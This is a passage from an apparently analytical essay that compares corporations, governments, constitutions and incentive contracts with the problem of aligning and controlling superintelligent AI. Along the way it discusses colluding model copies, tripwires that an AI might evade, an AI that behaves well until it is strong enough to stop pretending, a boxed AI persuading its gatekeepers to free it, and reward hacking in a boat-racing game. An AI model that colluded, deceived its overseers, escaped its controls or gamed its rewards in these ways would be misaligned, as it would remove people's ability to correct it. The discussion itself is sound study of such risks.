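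This need not be rare. If each director is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent combinations of views on p and q, the contradiction arises in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 percent. The figure approaches 25 percent for very large groups. If 60 percent of a large electorate accept p and 60 percent independently accept q, only about 36 percent accept both, so a contradiction is almost certain.

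One difficulty for List and Pettit is that members can vote against their own beliefs to get the outcome they want. If the board votes only on p and q, Ben can stop the factory by voting against p, even though he thinks demand will rise. The minutes will then record that the board expects no rise in demand, even though two of the three directors don't believe this. The board reached this result because Ben wanted to stop the factory, and anyone who treats it as the board's belief will probably mispredict what the board does next.

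*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of the dilemma and finds no gap between groups' attitudes and those of their members. It concludes that the theory is about how to design institutions and does not show that group minds exist. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) still asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's account with anthropologist Michael Tomasello's experimental work on how human cooperation evolved.

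The arithmetic holds whether or not groups have minds. An organisation can commit itself to things most of its members reject, even if every member is honest and sensible. But a recorded commitment is much less than a goal, which the organisation would have to keep pursuing as obstacles arise and its people change.

### Do corporations maximise shareholder value?

People usually take a corporation's goal to be increasing its shareholders' wealth, and some court rulings support this view. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Henry Ford, who had stopped paying special dividends to expand production and sell cheaper cars. The court said that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court applied much the same principle to the directors of Craigslist, who had tried to protect the company's culture at the expense of a shareholder,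 eBay. Kuipers quotes both rulings but concludes that directors may still consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this as serving the shareholders' long-term interests.

In a more recent case, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder sued the directors of Meta over which shareholder interests they must serve. According to Morris James' *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg, et al* (2024), he argued that rational investors own shares in many companies, so directors should do what is best for the economy as a whole. The court dismissed the suit. Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta, writes in *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024) that directors have a duty to maximise the long-term value of the corporation they serve, and no duty to protect their stockholders' other investments. Directors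 could therefore fulfil their duty even if the company harmed an investor's other holdings by more than he gained from its profits. Lawyers disagree about whether founders can opt out of this duty, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) calls the court's latest answer provisional.

In practice courts rarely enforce the duty, because the business judgment rule presumes that directors act in the company's best interests. The leading example involves the Chicago Cubs, who by the 1960s were the only major league baseball team without lights for night games. Casebriefs' *Shlensky v. Wrigley* reports that Philip Wrigley, who ran the Cubs, refused to install them because he thought night games would harm the surrounding neighbourhood. A minority shareholder sued, claiming that this lost the company money. The court dismissed the case, and H2O's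 *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a page for law students, states the principle that judges won't second-guess a board unless there is fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

Wrigley may simply have preferred baseball in the afternoon. But the court pointed out that a declining neighbourhood could eventually reduce the value of the ballpark, and directors can justify almost any decision by its long-term effects. H2O adds that Wrigley effectively gave away the rights to broadcast games on the radio, to make the team's brand more valuable. A judge has no good way to distinguish generosity from a long-term investment. So the law has much more effect on the reasons directors give than on what they do, except when someone is buying the company. Once a sale is inevitable, Kuipers notes, Delaware requires the board to get the highest price.

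If the law leaves managers this much freedom, they can use it for themselves. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested what managers want by studying American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. After these laws passed, the companies they protected paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. The managers seem to have wanted to avoid hard decisions rather than expand their companies.

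Managers who do care about the share price often aim at something easier to measure, and pay schemes encourage this. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a paper published in 2005, and about four in five said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

Kuipers argues that companies that fail to accumulate and protect wealth go out of business, so those that survive behave as if they had a drive to survive, whatever their managers want. He adds that "increasing shareholder value" really means increasing the company's own assets and power, since shareholders who cashed out would threaten its existence. His argument has some force where competition is fierce. But the Cubs had little competition, and the companies in the S&P 500 spent more than $900 billion in 2024 buying back their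 own shares, which is money that an agent bent on acquiring resources would not have given away.

Maximising shareholder value is therefore a fair first approximation of the goals of a company with strong rivals and watchful owners. It describes the Cubs poorly, because their goals were largely Wrigley's. The team installed lights for night games in 1988, after his family had sold it.

### What governments pursue

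Governments have no shareholders, and people who ascribe a single goal to them usually choose holding office, raising revenue or keeping the state secure.

The Foresight Institute's claim that the United States government maximises votes has a respected precedent in Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), which argued that parties choose policies to win elections. This explains why governments often announce tax cuts shortly before a vote. But holding office is a goal of politicians, and most civil servants, judges and soldiers keep their jobs when ministers lose theirs. Some politicians also care about other things. Robert Peel repealed Britain's tariffs on imported grain in 1846 although doing so split his party, and he was out of office within days.

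Revenue is useful for nearly everything else a ruler might want, so by instrumental convergence we would expect governments to seek it. Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that rulers collect as much as their circumstances allow. American Prohibition is evidence both for and against this view. The United States banned alcohol in 1920, even though it had been one of the federal government's main sources of tax. It ended the ban in 1933, when the Depression had greatly reduced income tax receipts and the government needed the money.

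"Realist" scholars of international relations say that states seek security. That fits a large country facing a strong enemy, but it does not fit Czechoslovakia, whose parliament voted in November 1992 to dissolve the country at the end of the year, though no enemy forced it to. Many of the politicians involved could expect careers in the two successor states, so they could dissolve the country without losing anything they cared about.

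In the right circumstances, each of these goals explains much of what governments do. Politicians think about votes when an election is near and about security when an enemy is nearby. The goals support one another, since taxes pay for armies and popular spending, and a government that loses a war often loses office. A government can therefore seem to have a single goal while its officials have several. None of the three goals is the general welfare, although voters and taxpayers can sometimes make achieving them depend on it.

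### Too incoherent to maximise anything

Some people conclude from facts like these that large institutions do not have goals in the relevant sense. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, is a classic source for this view. The Soviet Union took great care to ship nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. Its crews then built the launch sites in the standard Soviet layout without camouflage, so American analysts recognised them in photographs. This makes little sense as one agent's plan, but it makes more sense if one organisation handled the shipping and another built the sites by its usual routine.

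Majority voting can also leave a group without any consistent preference. Suppose three ministers are choosing between roads, the army and tax cuts.

- The transport minister prefers roads to the army and the army to tax cuts.
- The defence minister prefers the army to tax cuts and tax cuts to roads.
- The finance minister prefers tax cuts to roads and roads to the army.

Roads beat the army by two votes to one, the army beats tax cuts, and tax cuts beat roads, so the cabinet has no option it likes best. If the ministers vote first on the army against tax cuts and then on the winner against roads, roads win. If they start with roads against the army, tax cuts win. The outcome depends on who sets the agenda, and an outsider who concluded that the cabinet likes roads best would be mistaken.

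Even an organisation with consistent preferences may stop looking once it finds an option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing.

List replies that disagreement inside a group doesn't count against its being an agent, as long as treating it as one still explains its behaviour overall. He uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls something an intentional system if we can usefully predict much of its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Most individual people pass this test easily, even though they also have conflicting desires.

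Agency is a matter of degree, and the degree can change. The critics are right that institutions are seldom maximisers, but an institution can still do a great deal without being one. In early 1942, American car factories stopped making civilian cars and turned to tanks and aircraft. For the next three years, one could have predicted the behaviour of the United States very well from a single goal, winning the war. The same method would have worked badly in 1935.

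### Drexler's open agency model

Large organisations already build factories and develop drugs without a unified agent that does all the planning and acting. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, finds this hopeful and proposes in *The Open Agency Model* that people organise highly capable AI in the same way.

Under Drexler's proposal, some AI models generate many different plans, and others criticise the plans and help people choose among them. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan, with a fixed budget and schedule, and others audit the results. A planning model receives its goal as a prompt, so it has no goal of its own to defend, and people discard most of its plans. The plans have to be readable because another system has to carry them out. These are roles, and a single very capable model could fill all of them.

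Companies already separate roles in this way. The law gives the company its purpose, the board makes plans, and employees supply most of the information and do the work. It is less clear that this separation is why companies can be corrected. One of Drexler's readers replied that corporations and totalitarian regimes also have many parts, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The reader also pointed out that a system can go wrong even if every part behaves well, and that nothing prevents people from giving a single agent a budget and a deadline.

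Another reader doubted that choosing among plans gives people much control. Picking the best of four billion proposals conveys only 32 bits of information about what someone wants, because 2³² is about four billion. A one-kilobyte proposal contains about 8,000 bits, and the people choosing have no say over most of them. The reader thought it would be better to compare proposals two at a time and revise them after each comparison, since two billion comparisons would convey two billion bits. A human committee would not have time to review four billion proposals or make two billion comparisons.

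Collusion is another problem. A human auditor and a human manager have different careers and can expose each other. If copies of one model fill both roles and share a hidden aim, the auditor has no reason to report the manager. Drexler's architecture is most convincing where different systems fill the roles, or where people can check the work themselves. He does not claim that it removes the danger of unified agents. Somebody might still build one, and he thinks preventing catastrophe may require a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

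*Decomposing Agency*, a later post partly inspired by Drexler's work, explores other ways to separate planning from goals. A co-author has since written that it raises many more questions than it answers.

Even if all this works, competition could undo it. Suppose two companies defend computer networks against attack. One sends every plan through critics and a human manager, and the other lets a single system plan and act. The single system responds sooner and can learn directly from the results of its actions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued for similar reasons that AI systems that only give advice will lose to systems that act.

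Drexler accepts that single agents may be more efficient at tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving, and thinks his model suits slower projects. Review adds relatively little time when the rest of a project is slow. If a project takes 1,000 days and 10 of them are review, dropping the review saves 1 percent of the time. But if AI cuts the other 990 days to 90, the same review takes up 10 percent of the project, and a company in a race will be more tempted to skip it.

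*The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts the opposite for at least part of the economy. In its model, AI lowers the cost of coordination, so work moves from large firms to a competitive market of small specialised agents connected by standard protocols. Adding a supplier to such a market should cost about the same however many there already are, and total coordination costs should stay in proportion to the work done. Both predictions are testable. The model also includes conditions under which control becomes centralised again, so it does not imply that specialists win everywhere. Each agent in the market could still be unified, with a goal of its own, even if nobody is in charge of the whole.

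### Which worries need a coherent goal

Perverse instantiation can occur in an organisation that has no goal of its own. It needs only strong pressure towards a measure that differs from what people want, and a market can supply that pressure as easily as an agent can. The executives who would cut research to meet an earnings target are a small example. An AI system with confused and changing goals could do harm in the same way, and so could an open agency whose critics all used the same bad measure.

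To seek power or resist correction, a system has to keep an aim for long enough that money, or staying switched on, would help it achieve that aim. It doesn't have to maximise anything. A weaker kind of resistance needs no common goal, since a government department is hard to close if every official defends his own job. But this resistance is unreliable. Officials can be persuaded to give way one at a time with offers of jobs elsewhere, and Czechoslovakia's politicians dissolved their own country.

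The fear that an AI would behave well for years, until it was strong enough to stop pretending, depends most on coherence, because every part of the system that knew the real aim would have to share it and keep it secret. Large organisations are bad at this because their members want different things and some of them leak secrets. A single AI model, or many copies with the same aim, might be much better at it. The history of governments and corporations is therefore reasonably good evidence about the effects of badly chosen measures, but much weaker evidence about long-term deception.

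## Constitutional limits on government and proposed limits on a superintelligence

People who write constitutions assume that the people in government will want various things, some of them bad, and look for ways to limit the damage. They seldom try to work out what the government itself wants. James Madison gave the classic account of how to limit the damage in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to adopt the United States Constitution.

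Madison's problem was how to make a government able to control the people under it and then oblige it to control itself. A government too weak to do harm would also be too weak to collect taxes or stop a riot. Elections are the main control on a strong government, but Madison thought experience had taught people not to rely on them alone.

Madison's extra precaution was to divide the government into branches and give the officials in each one both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. This doesn't require public spirit, since a senator who cares only about his own importance will still fight a president who tries to bypass the Senate. Madison also wanted officials to depend on the other branches as little as possible for their pay, because a judge whose income depends on the legislature isn't really independent.

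He also wanted each branch's defences to match the danger it faced. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he favoured strengthening the executive and splitting the legislature into two houses elected in different ways.

Madison remarked that if angels governed, controls on government would be unnecessary. Alignment researchers are in effect trying to build such an angel. Others hope to control a superintelligence whatever its goals, which is closer to Madison's approach to government. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), by the philosopher John Danaher, explains that Bostrom calls the first approach motivation selection and the second capability control.

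A reader called Brandon, commenting on the philosopher Richard Chappell's 2014 review *Bostrom's Superintelligence*, compared a list of a government's powers to direct specification, in which programmers work out what people value and code it into the machine. He compared checks and balances to stunting, which means hampering the AI, and to tripwires, which shut it down if it crosses some line.

Last, Brandon compared the education of rulers, which Plato insisted on in the *Republic*, to domesticity and indirect normativity. Domesticity means giving an AI goals that limit what it tries to interfere with. Under indirect normativity, the AI has to work out what people would want if they were fully informed and ideally rational, instead of following a list of values.

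He saw two main differences. A failed government is bad but almost never threatens to wipe out humanity, and it is simpler to hardwire something into a machine than into people.

### Enumerated powers and direct specification

Article I of the United States Constitution lists what Congress may do, and the Tenth Amendment reserves all other powers to the states or the people. Congress may regulate commerce between the states, for example, but it has no general power to make people behave well.

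In 1995 the Supreme Court enforced the Constitution's list of Congress's powers by striking down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that guns lead to crime and that crime hurts the national economy. Five of the nine justices rejected this argument because it would let Congress regulate almost anything. Congress then passed nearly the same ban, but limited it to guns that had moved in or affected interstate commerce, which covers nearly all guns.

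In 1942 the same list restrained Congress much less. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, grew more wheat than his federal quota allowed and meant to use the extra on his own farm. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty, ruling that Congress's power over interstate commerce covered even wheat that never left the farm. The justices reasoned that if many farmers did as Filburn did, they would buy less wheat and so affect its price across the country.

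A list of powers therefore depends heavily on whoever interprets it. Bostrom makes this point in *Superintelligence*, where he says a legal system may be the closest thing we have to a set of rules for a superintelligence, but he does not find this encouraging. Legal systems developed through long trial and error, they govern societies that change fairly slowly, and legislators can revise them. Judges and juries also apply "a measure of common sense and human decency" to reject logically possible readings that the lawmakers obviously didn't intend. Bostrom concludes that humans probably can't write a complex set of rules for very varied circumstances and get it right the first time.

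*Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group as Grace's notes on forms of superintelligence, gives Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as an example of direct specification. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A sufficiently literal robot could obey it by locking everyone indoors, an interpretation that a human judge would quickly reject.

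Bostrom wrote before large language models, which are rather good at inferring what a rule's author meant. Even then, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) disputed his view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement. Developers now use written principles in training. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes one such method, constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers using a written "constitution".

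Constitutional AI supplies the common sense needed to interpret a constitution, but not a separate judge. The Supreme Court can restrain Congress partly because the justices are not members of Congress. In constitutional AI, a model drafts the answer and a model also judges it, and *Living constitutions* notes that the feedback can be no better than the model that gives it. A superintelligence would understand its constitution, but if its goals conflicted with that constitution, it would also be much better than any human lawyer at finding a reading that allowed them.

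### Rivals of similar strength

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to seize them, and he returned them at once. The Court had no troops to enforce its ruling, but Truman needed the cooperation of Congress and the public, who would not have supported him if he had defied it.

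In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The police had arrested many of the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers surrounded the rest. The law was due to lapse after four years, but by then nobody could refuse its renewal. Madison's mechanism depends on each branch having some means of defending itself, but the deputies had lost theirs, and some no longer wanted to defend parliament.

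Matching the defence to the attack is the hardest of Madison's conditions to meet with a superintelligence. One approach is to stunt the AI. Danaher's summary of Bostrom's book, published by the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technology, gives slow hardware, less memory and restricted data as examples. But an AI stunted too much is just ordinary software, and one stunted too little may overcome the handicap. Madison faced the same trade-off with governments. Restricting the data to a narrow subject such as peptide chemistry may not help, because a clever enough system could infer a good deal about the rest of the world from it.

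Tripwires can monitor an AI's behaviour, its abilities or its internal workings. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a political tripwire in the European Union. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law deals with something better left to member states. If the objections reach a third of the votes, the European Commission has to review the proposal. Parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, over a draft law on the right to strike. The Commission did not accept their objections but withdrew the draft because, it said, national governments did not support it. The next year, parliaments triggered another review, over a plan for a European public prosecutor, and the Commission went ahead with the plan.

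An alarm only helps if whoever hears it is able and willing to act. Bostrom worries about this too, since developers who become impatient with tripwires that keep stopping their work may undermine them. He also thinks an advanced AI might evade a tripwire in a way nobody anticipated.

Rost argues that political checks depend on overseers being able to roughly follow what they oversee. A central bank, for example, publishes its minutes, its officials testify to legislators, and politicians decide whom to appoint. These checks are fairly independent, so if the minutes are obscure, legislators with a few economists on their staff can still see that inflation is above target and replace the governor. With a superintelligence, all the checks could fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the superintelligence's performance.

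If three checks each miss one serious fault in ten and fail independently, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all fail for the same reason, one in ten gets past them, and three checks are no better than one.

Other AI systems might be better rivals to a superintelligence than people would be. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a separation of powers for economies of AI agents, in which the agents make rules, software carries them out and humans adjudicate. No branch can do another's job. The humans see a record of the agents' actions and votes, and have to notice if something is wrong. That seems reasonable with today's agents, but with superintelligent ones the human branch would be the weak one. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) would divide power more widely, among AI systems, people, states and enterprises.

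Rost's analysis assumes a single superintelligence, but he accepts that several with different objectives might check each other. If they did not collude, they would meet Madison's condition about strength. But Madison also wanted all the branches to depend ultimately on the people, and rival superintelligences could check each other without having any reason to protect humans.

### Officials who can refuse

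A ruler also has to work through other people, who may refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. In Germany in 1933, by contrast, most civil servants and judges stayed in their posts and obeyed the new government.

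An AI that carried out every order would remove this safeguard, because a president could give it the job instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues for AI agents that refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the person they work for.

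We want a soldier to refuse to fire on a crowd, but we do not want a general to refuse to give up his command. Similarly, an AI that can disobey its operators for good reasons may also disobey them when they try to correct it. The obvious answer is to let it decline to act but make it corrigible, the term AI researchers use for a system that accepts correction and shutdown. Rost points out that a superintelligence would be accepting limits it could overcome. Either it wants to accept them, in which case somebody has already solved much of the alignment problem, or its design makes escape impossible, which nobody has shown how to do for a system that capable.

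### Education, domesticity and indirect normativity

Cincinnatus is a famous example of domesticity. The Romans appointed him dictator in 458 BC during a military emergency, which gave him almost unlimited power for up to six months. He won his war, resigned after sixteen days and went back to his farm. The story comes from historians who wrote centuries later and liked morally instructive examples, but George Washington, whom Americans often compared to Cincinnatus, did give up command of a victorious army in 1783.

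Nero became emperor at sixteen. His tutor, the philosopher Seneca, wrote him an essay on mercy. Nero's first few years as emperor went fairly well, but he later had his mother killed, and in AD 65 he ordered Seneca to commit suicide.

Rost thinks character only partly explains why Cincinnatus stepped down. Cincinnatus also lived among people who expected him to do so, and he would have suffered for it if he had stayed. Education works best when the community can keep enforcing the lesson, and for fourteen years nobody in Rome could enforce it on Nero. It also helps that teacher and pupil are both human. A tutor can assume that a boy wants friends and approval, because nearly all boys do.

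A superintelligence might have no such needs, and it would be at least as hard to punish as Nero. People could still try to teach it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) calls alignment an educational strategy, as distinct from forbidding or confining such machines. It describes the hope that AI systems could learn legal principles well enough to become law-abiding, so that the law would shape their goals as well as punish their actions.

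Indirect normativity is more ambitious than anything Seneca attempted. Plato's rulers study for decades to understand for themselves what is good, because no written law covers every case. The citizens must then trust their judgment. Similarly, if a superintelligence told us that better-informed people would want something we hate, it might be right, but we could not easily tell whether it was mistaken or lying.

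### Time to amend

Constitutions also contain plain mistakes. Under the original US Constitution, each presidential elector cast two votes without saying which was for president and which for vice-president. As a result, Thomas Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, tied with 73 votes each in the election of 1800. The House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose Jefferson, and an amendment corrected the rule in 1804.

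Poland took longer. Any member of its parliament could veto a law and end the session, which made the state almost impossible to govern or defend. The Poles abolished this veto in 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

People can correct a mistake in a constitution only if they survive it and are still strong enough to amend the document. Brandon's point about extinction matters here because there would be no second attempt. Bostrom thinks people must put controls in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may have a decisive advantage over them. Chesterman similarly argues that licences, liability and penalties work only if the state can compel obedience. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt.

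This argument is strongest if the change is sudden. If AI systems improve gradually, their developers can make mistakes with weak ones and learn from them, as the drafters of constitutions did. Those lessons may stop applying once a system is capable enough to resist correction, and nobody knows when that will be. Early mistakes are still useful because they can reveal a flaw before it does more harm. The electoral tie between Jefferson and Burr, for example, would have been much more dangerous during an invasion.

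### The state in its boxes

A thought experiment from an online discussion of intrusive government reverses the comparison. It describes a system that people designed to make their lives better. The system is not human, though it is easy to think of it as a person. Similar systems have sometimes failed disastrously. This one has surprised its designers several times but has done nothing catastrophic. Nobody can prove that its goals are stable or match the reader's own.

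The designers put this system inside a series of "boxes" that limit what it can do. It has already broken out of some of the inner ones without doing any obvious harm. It is now asking for your help to get out of another, on the grounds that it could do wonderful things for you outside, and you have to decide whether to help.

In this analogy, the state takes the place of the AI. The person who posed the question suggested that readers who already feared AI might learn from the comparison to be more careful about government. But Americans have often helped their government exceed its constitutional limits, and have sometimes been right to. The broad reading of the Commerce Clause that upheld Filburn's penalty also allowed Congress to ban racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants in 1964, and few people now want to restore the earlier limits.

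Someone replied that the state consists of human beings with minds much like ours, whereas nobody knows an AI's basic values. The answer was that humans have committed everything we call inhumane. That is true, and it undercuts any claim that humans are kinder than an AI, but humans are still easier to predict. Citizens have a fair idea of what a police force will do with more power because they know how people use power.

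When a government asks for more power, its opponents can argue against the request about as ably as ministers argue for it. An AI in a box might be far more persuasive than anyone arguing against it. Bostrom worries that it could trick its human gatekeepers even through a text terminal, although this would be harder if it could answer only yes or no.

### Which problem is harder?

In another online debate, one participant argued that a general method for making an intelligence friendly should also produce "Friendly Politics", because politics is a kind of intelligence that turns many people's values into rules through a process no single person controls. But people cannot agree on which political systems are friendly, so the participant doubted that any set of values for an AI could be acceptable to nearly everyone, and thought we might have to settle for one that suited a plurality.

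One critic thought this was a problem for later. If we could get an AI to enforce the United States Constitution, or to do whatever Queen Elizabeth II wanted, the result might be unpleasant but would be no worse than many states in history. The hard part is making the machine understand that the Queen wants a more peaceful world rather than a brain flooded with dopamine.

Others thought politics was harder because it has to work through people, who respond to their own incentives whatever the rules say. Those who seek office are also often not the ones you would choose. An engineer can build an AI from parts, such as lines of code, that have no interests of their own.

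Both sides assumed that programmers would write the AI's goals. One of Chappell's readers had already questioned this in 2014, pointing out that an AI that copied a human brain would have no goals written into it, and that a Google network had learned to recognise cats without anyone telling it to look for them. Today's models also learn from examples, and nobody chooses what each part of the network does. Hardwiring has turned out to be much harder than Brandon expected, and his comparison with education now looks closer to how developers work.

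The Queen's case has become easier, since a language model can explain what she would have meant, though it may not act on what it understands. Developers also have a large advantage over the framers of constitutions, because they can copy a model, test it in thousands of situations and retrain it before releasing it. I would still rather have a bad constitution than a badly aligned superintelligence, because people have often recovered from bad constitutions.

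### A benevolent master

Suppose that somebody solves all these problems and builds a superintelligence that cares about us. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks we should not want it even then. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument in three premises:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.

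The argument relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. According to Pettit, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices and you have no control over that interference, even if they never interfere. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time. Citizens can live freely under a government because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. They could not overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow concludes that we would be its pets, even if it treated us kindly.

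Luck replies that the same argument would imply we should not want God to exist, since nobody can overthrow God either. Many people would find that conclusion hard to accept, though a committed republican might agree with it.

Luck also has an argument that does not depend on religion. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. A friendly superintelligence that could never act against our wishes would have to let this happen, whereas one that could dominate us would step in, and Luck thinks that would be the better future. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while somebody is still able to stop us for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and few people think they should lose it.

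This is a good reply to the claim that domination is always worse than the alternative, but it is less convincing as a reason to accept a particular master. Children grow up, and courts can remove them from parents who abuse their power. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

Madison wrote that one way to protect a minority from the majority is to create a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this was unreliable protection, because such a power might side with the majority or turn against everyone. Luck's superintelligence would be a power of this kind. It might be as good as Luck hopes, but if it were not, the people under it could do nothing about it.

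## Incentives, contracts and promises

Most people who delegate a task are better placed than Luck's humans would be under a superintelligence. A shareholder can help remove a manager, and a patient can choose another surgeon. But managers and surgeons still know things their clients don't, and they have interests of their own. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the one that carries it out the agent. (List uses "agent" differently, to mean anything with goals.) The principal-agent problem is how to get the agent to do what the principal wants when the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does.

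### Paying for results

Suppose the owner of a company hires a salesman. His sales equal his effort, e, plus luck, which averages zero and has variance s. The owner sees the sales but not the effort, so she can't tell a lazy salesman from an unlucky one. She pays him a salary, b, plus a share, a, of his sales.

Effort costs him ce²/2, so each extra hour is harder than the last. He also dislikes risk. His pay varies with his luck, and he would give up ra²s/2 to have a steady income instead, where r measures how much he dislikes risk. The job is therefore worth this much to him:

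$$b + ae - \tfrac{1}{2}ce^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}ra^2s$$

He does best by choosing e = a/c. A larger share makes him work harder, but it also exposes him to more luck, and the owner has to raise his salary to make up for that. The salary only moves money from one of them to the other. Their combined gain is a/c − a²/2c − ra²s/2, which is largest when

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + rcs}$$

With r = 2, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the best share is 0.25, and together they gain 0.125. If sales depended only on effort, the best share would be 1 and they would gain 0.5. When luck also affects sales, paying him the full value of what he sells would be worse than not hiring him, because the risk would cost 1.5 and his work would add only 0.5.

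If the salesman didn't mind risk at all, r would be zero and the best share would again be 1. The owner could sell him the business for a fixed sum and let him keep the profits. Nobody knows whether an advanced AI would mind risk. If it didn't, this model suggests it would be easy to motivate, as long as the owner could measure everything she cared about.

### Sales and safety

A principal usually can't measure everything she wants an agent to do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting from the American debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

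Now suppose that the owner hires a factory manager, who is responsible for both sales and safety. She can measure sales but not safety, at least until there is an accident. The manager takes some pride in both, so he will put moderate effort into each for a plain salary. But effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring. If he spends t₁ on sales and t₂ on safety, let his cost be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2 - t_1 - t_2$$

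His best response to each possible share of sales is then as follows.

| Share of sales paid to him | Effort on sales | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

The manager cares as much about safety in the last row as in the first, but sales now pay so well that he spends all his effort on them.

With the same r and s as before, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best share of (4 − 2v)/13, where v is how much the owner values safety effort relative to sales effort. If she values them equally, she should pay him about 15 percent of sales. If she values safety effort twice as much, she should pay him only a salary. If she values it more than that, the share is negative, which means fining him for sales. He could avoid the fine by hiding sales, so she would do better to pay only the salary.

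This problem doesn't depend on aversion to risk. In another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's models, a homeowner hires a builder whose attention to detail is essential but impossible to measure. Anyone can check whether he finishes on time. The best contract pays a flat fee even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why home improvement contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common. Commercial building contracts often do, because the customers can specify and check quality more easily. An AI that was indifferent to risk would therefore still neglect whatever its makers could not measure.

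Sears, then one of the largest American retailers, paid the service advisers in its car repair shops commission and set them sales quotas. The company could easily count the repairs they sold, but it was much harder to check whether each car had needed them. In 1992 California's Department of Consumer Affairs accused Sears of selling unnecessary repairs to undercover state investigators on nearly nine in ten visits. Sears denied that it had set out to cheat anyone, but it stopped paying the advisers commission.

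Other firms seem to have avoided the mistake. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants when Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90 percent of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees benefit from their restaurants' future profits, so they have a reason to look after them even when short-term sales pay well. An employed manager who kept the same share of sales might neglect the restaurant and then leave. This evidence fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since franchisees and employees may differ in other ways.

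### What the contract leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this economics to AI by comparing a contract to a reward function, which scores each action an AI system might take in each situation. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but people almost never manage to write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People can't foresee everything, careful drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

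Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect points by circling a few targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such errors are routine and largely unavoidable.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" borrows an example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in its way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes will walk round the vase. She knows that she may have to pay for it or lose her job if she breaks it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and social norms have in effect added a term to her contract that tells her to avoid such damage.

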